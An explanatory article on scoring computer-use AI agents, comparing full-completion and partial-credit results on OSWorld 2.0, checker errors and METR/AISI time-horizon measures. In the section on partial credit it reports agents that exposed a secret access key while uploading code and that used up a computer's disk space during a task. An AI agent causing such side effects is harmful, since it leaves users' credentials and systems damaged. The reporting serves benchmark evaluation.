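| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Partial score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

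The best model, Opus 4.8, passed more than half of the checkpoints and finished a fifth of the tasks. If each of 27 checkpoints had an independent 0.548 probability of passing, the chance of finishing a task would be about one in ten million. The formula for equal, independent steps therefore predicts far too few completions here, whereas it predicted slightly too many on the AISI range. Tasks differ in difficulty, and the checkpoints within a task tend to pass or fail together, for instance when several depend on the same piece of information.

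The two scores can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but finished about six fewer tasks. According to Yuan and colleagues, the Opus models are better at turning partial progress into finished work. The scores can also move in opposite directions for a single model. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, more reasoning raised Sonnet 4.6's partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%, while its full completion fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task out of 108.

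Completion also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished any task of more than 163 minutes, although partial scores stayed high. More steps with the same reliability per step would produce this pattern, and so would harder individual steps.

### Why 72.6% is not an advance on 20.6%

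In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for its new model. This is a partial score, so the comparable June figure is 54.8%, not the best full-completion score of 20.6%. The 72.6% and 54.8% scores also come from different tests. Yuan and colleagues ran all 108 tasks in the 24 June release, while OpenAI ran only the tasks in the 8 August release that work without internet access. The tracking site Steel warns that the two releases differ in both tasks and grading. OpenAI also reports the best result across all levels of reasoning effort.

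Comparisons within OpenAI's table are safer. On the same subset and partial score, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 65.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 70.2%. Astra was 2.4 points ahead of Opus 5, its nearest competitor there.

OpenAI's table has no full-completion score for Astra, but results from other systems allow a rough estimate. In one of Snorkel AI's entries, Opus 5 had a partial score of 73.1% and finished 33.3% of the tasks. Steel lists a self-reported result from the company Simular, whose system had a partial score of 73.0% and finished 28.3%. If partial scores and completion rates are related similarly on the offline subset, Astra finished about three tasks in ten.

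Full completion has nonetheless risen a lot since June. Opus 5 leads Snorkel AI's leaderboard with 44.3% full completion and 77.7% partial credit. A second entry with the same model and settings has 31.4% and 68.3%, so comparing two models from a single entry each is unreliable under either score.

### What steps are worth

A score based on steps depends on how the designer divides the task. Suppose an agent always completes the easy half of a task but never the hard half. It scores 50% if each half is one checkpoint, but 80% if the easy half is split into four. Yuan and colleagues had two people complete each task and check that the weights were balanced, which guards against the worst cases but leaves the weights a matter of judgement. AISI's average counts the 32 steps of The Last Ones equally, though they are not equally hard.

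An agent may also complete many steps without doing anything useful for the user. If it gathers every receipt and fills in every field but never submits the expense claim, it passes nearly all of the checkpoints and the user gets no refund. Wei's argument that people want the exact answer is stronger here than in arithmetic, because most steps of a long task matter only as a means to finishing it. In the simulated attack, however, the intermediate steps matter in themselves, because an intruder who gets halfway into a real network may already have done harm. AISI marks the significant milestones on its chart.

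Partial credit can also reward work that leaves the user worse off. Yuan and colleagues describe an agent that successfully uploaded a code project but exposed a secret access key stored in it. Another agent used up a computer's remaining disk space by downloading audio files for a mixing task. OSWorld 2.0 records such side effects in separate safety reports, so neither of its two main scores reflects them.

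Completion scores can also be wrong because the software that checks the result makes mistakes. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five older benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the checker rejected the result although the agent had done the task, and in 4.7% the task was broken. For the original OSWorld, 17.5% of the verdicts were wrong. In one run on another benchmark, WebArena, the agent correctly listed the five items the task asked for but was still marked as failing. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not estimate how many passes were wrong.

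Such errors lower the all-or-nothing score more when a task has many checkpoints. If each of 27 checkpoints wrongly rejected correct work 1% of the time, a perfect agent would average 99% on the partial score but only 76% on full completion. Yuan and colleagues looked for checks that punished harmless differences in format, and either loosened them, tightened the instructions or removed the task. They also looked for checks that accepted wrong work, such as one that tested only the waypoints of a walking route and would therefore accept a driving route. Language models judge 11.5% of the total score, and Dong and colleagues argue that each such judge needs testing too.

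### A continuous measure from pass-or-fail results

METR, a research non-profit, gets a continuous measure without partial credit. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Each attempt either passes or fails, but the tasks range from minutes to many hours, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. Suppose a model passes 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 10% of six-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is one hour, and its 80% horizon, read off the same curve, is about 19 minutes. If a better model has the same curve shifted right, with a 50% horizon of two hours, it passes about 70% of the one-hour tasks and 21% of the six-hour ones. Small gains at every task length therefore raise the horizon.

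AISI builds the same kind of measure for cybersecurity from a set of short, separate tasks. It leaves out its attack simulations because it has only two. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The human times are a weak point because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

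Estimating where the curve falls also requires failures. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps that low limit partly because, without it, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon.

The smooth measure did not make these models predictable either. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the first two models to finish The Last Ones, were then well above both trends. In May AISI could not yet tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.
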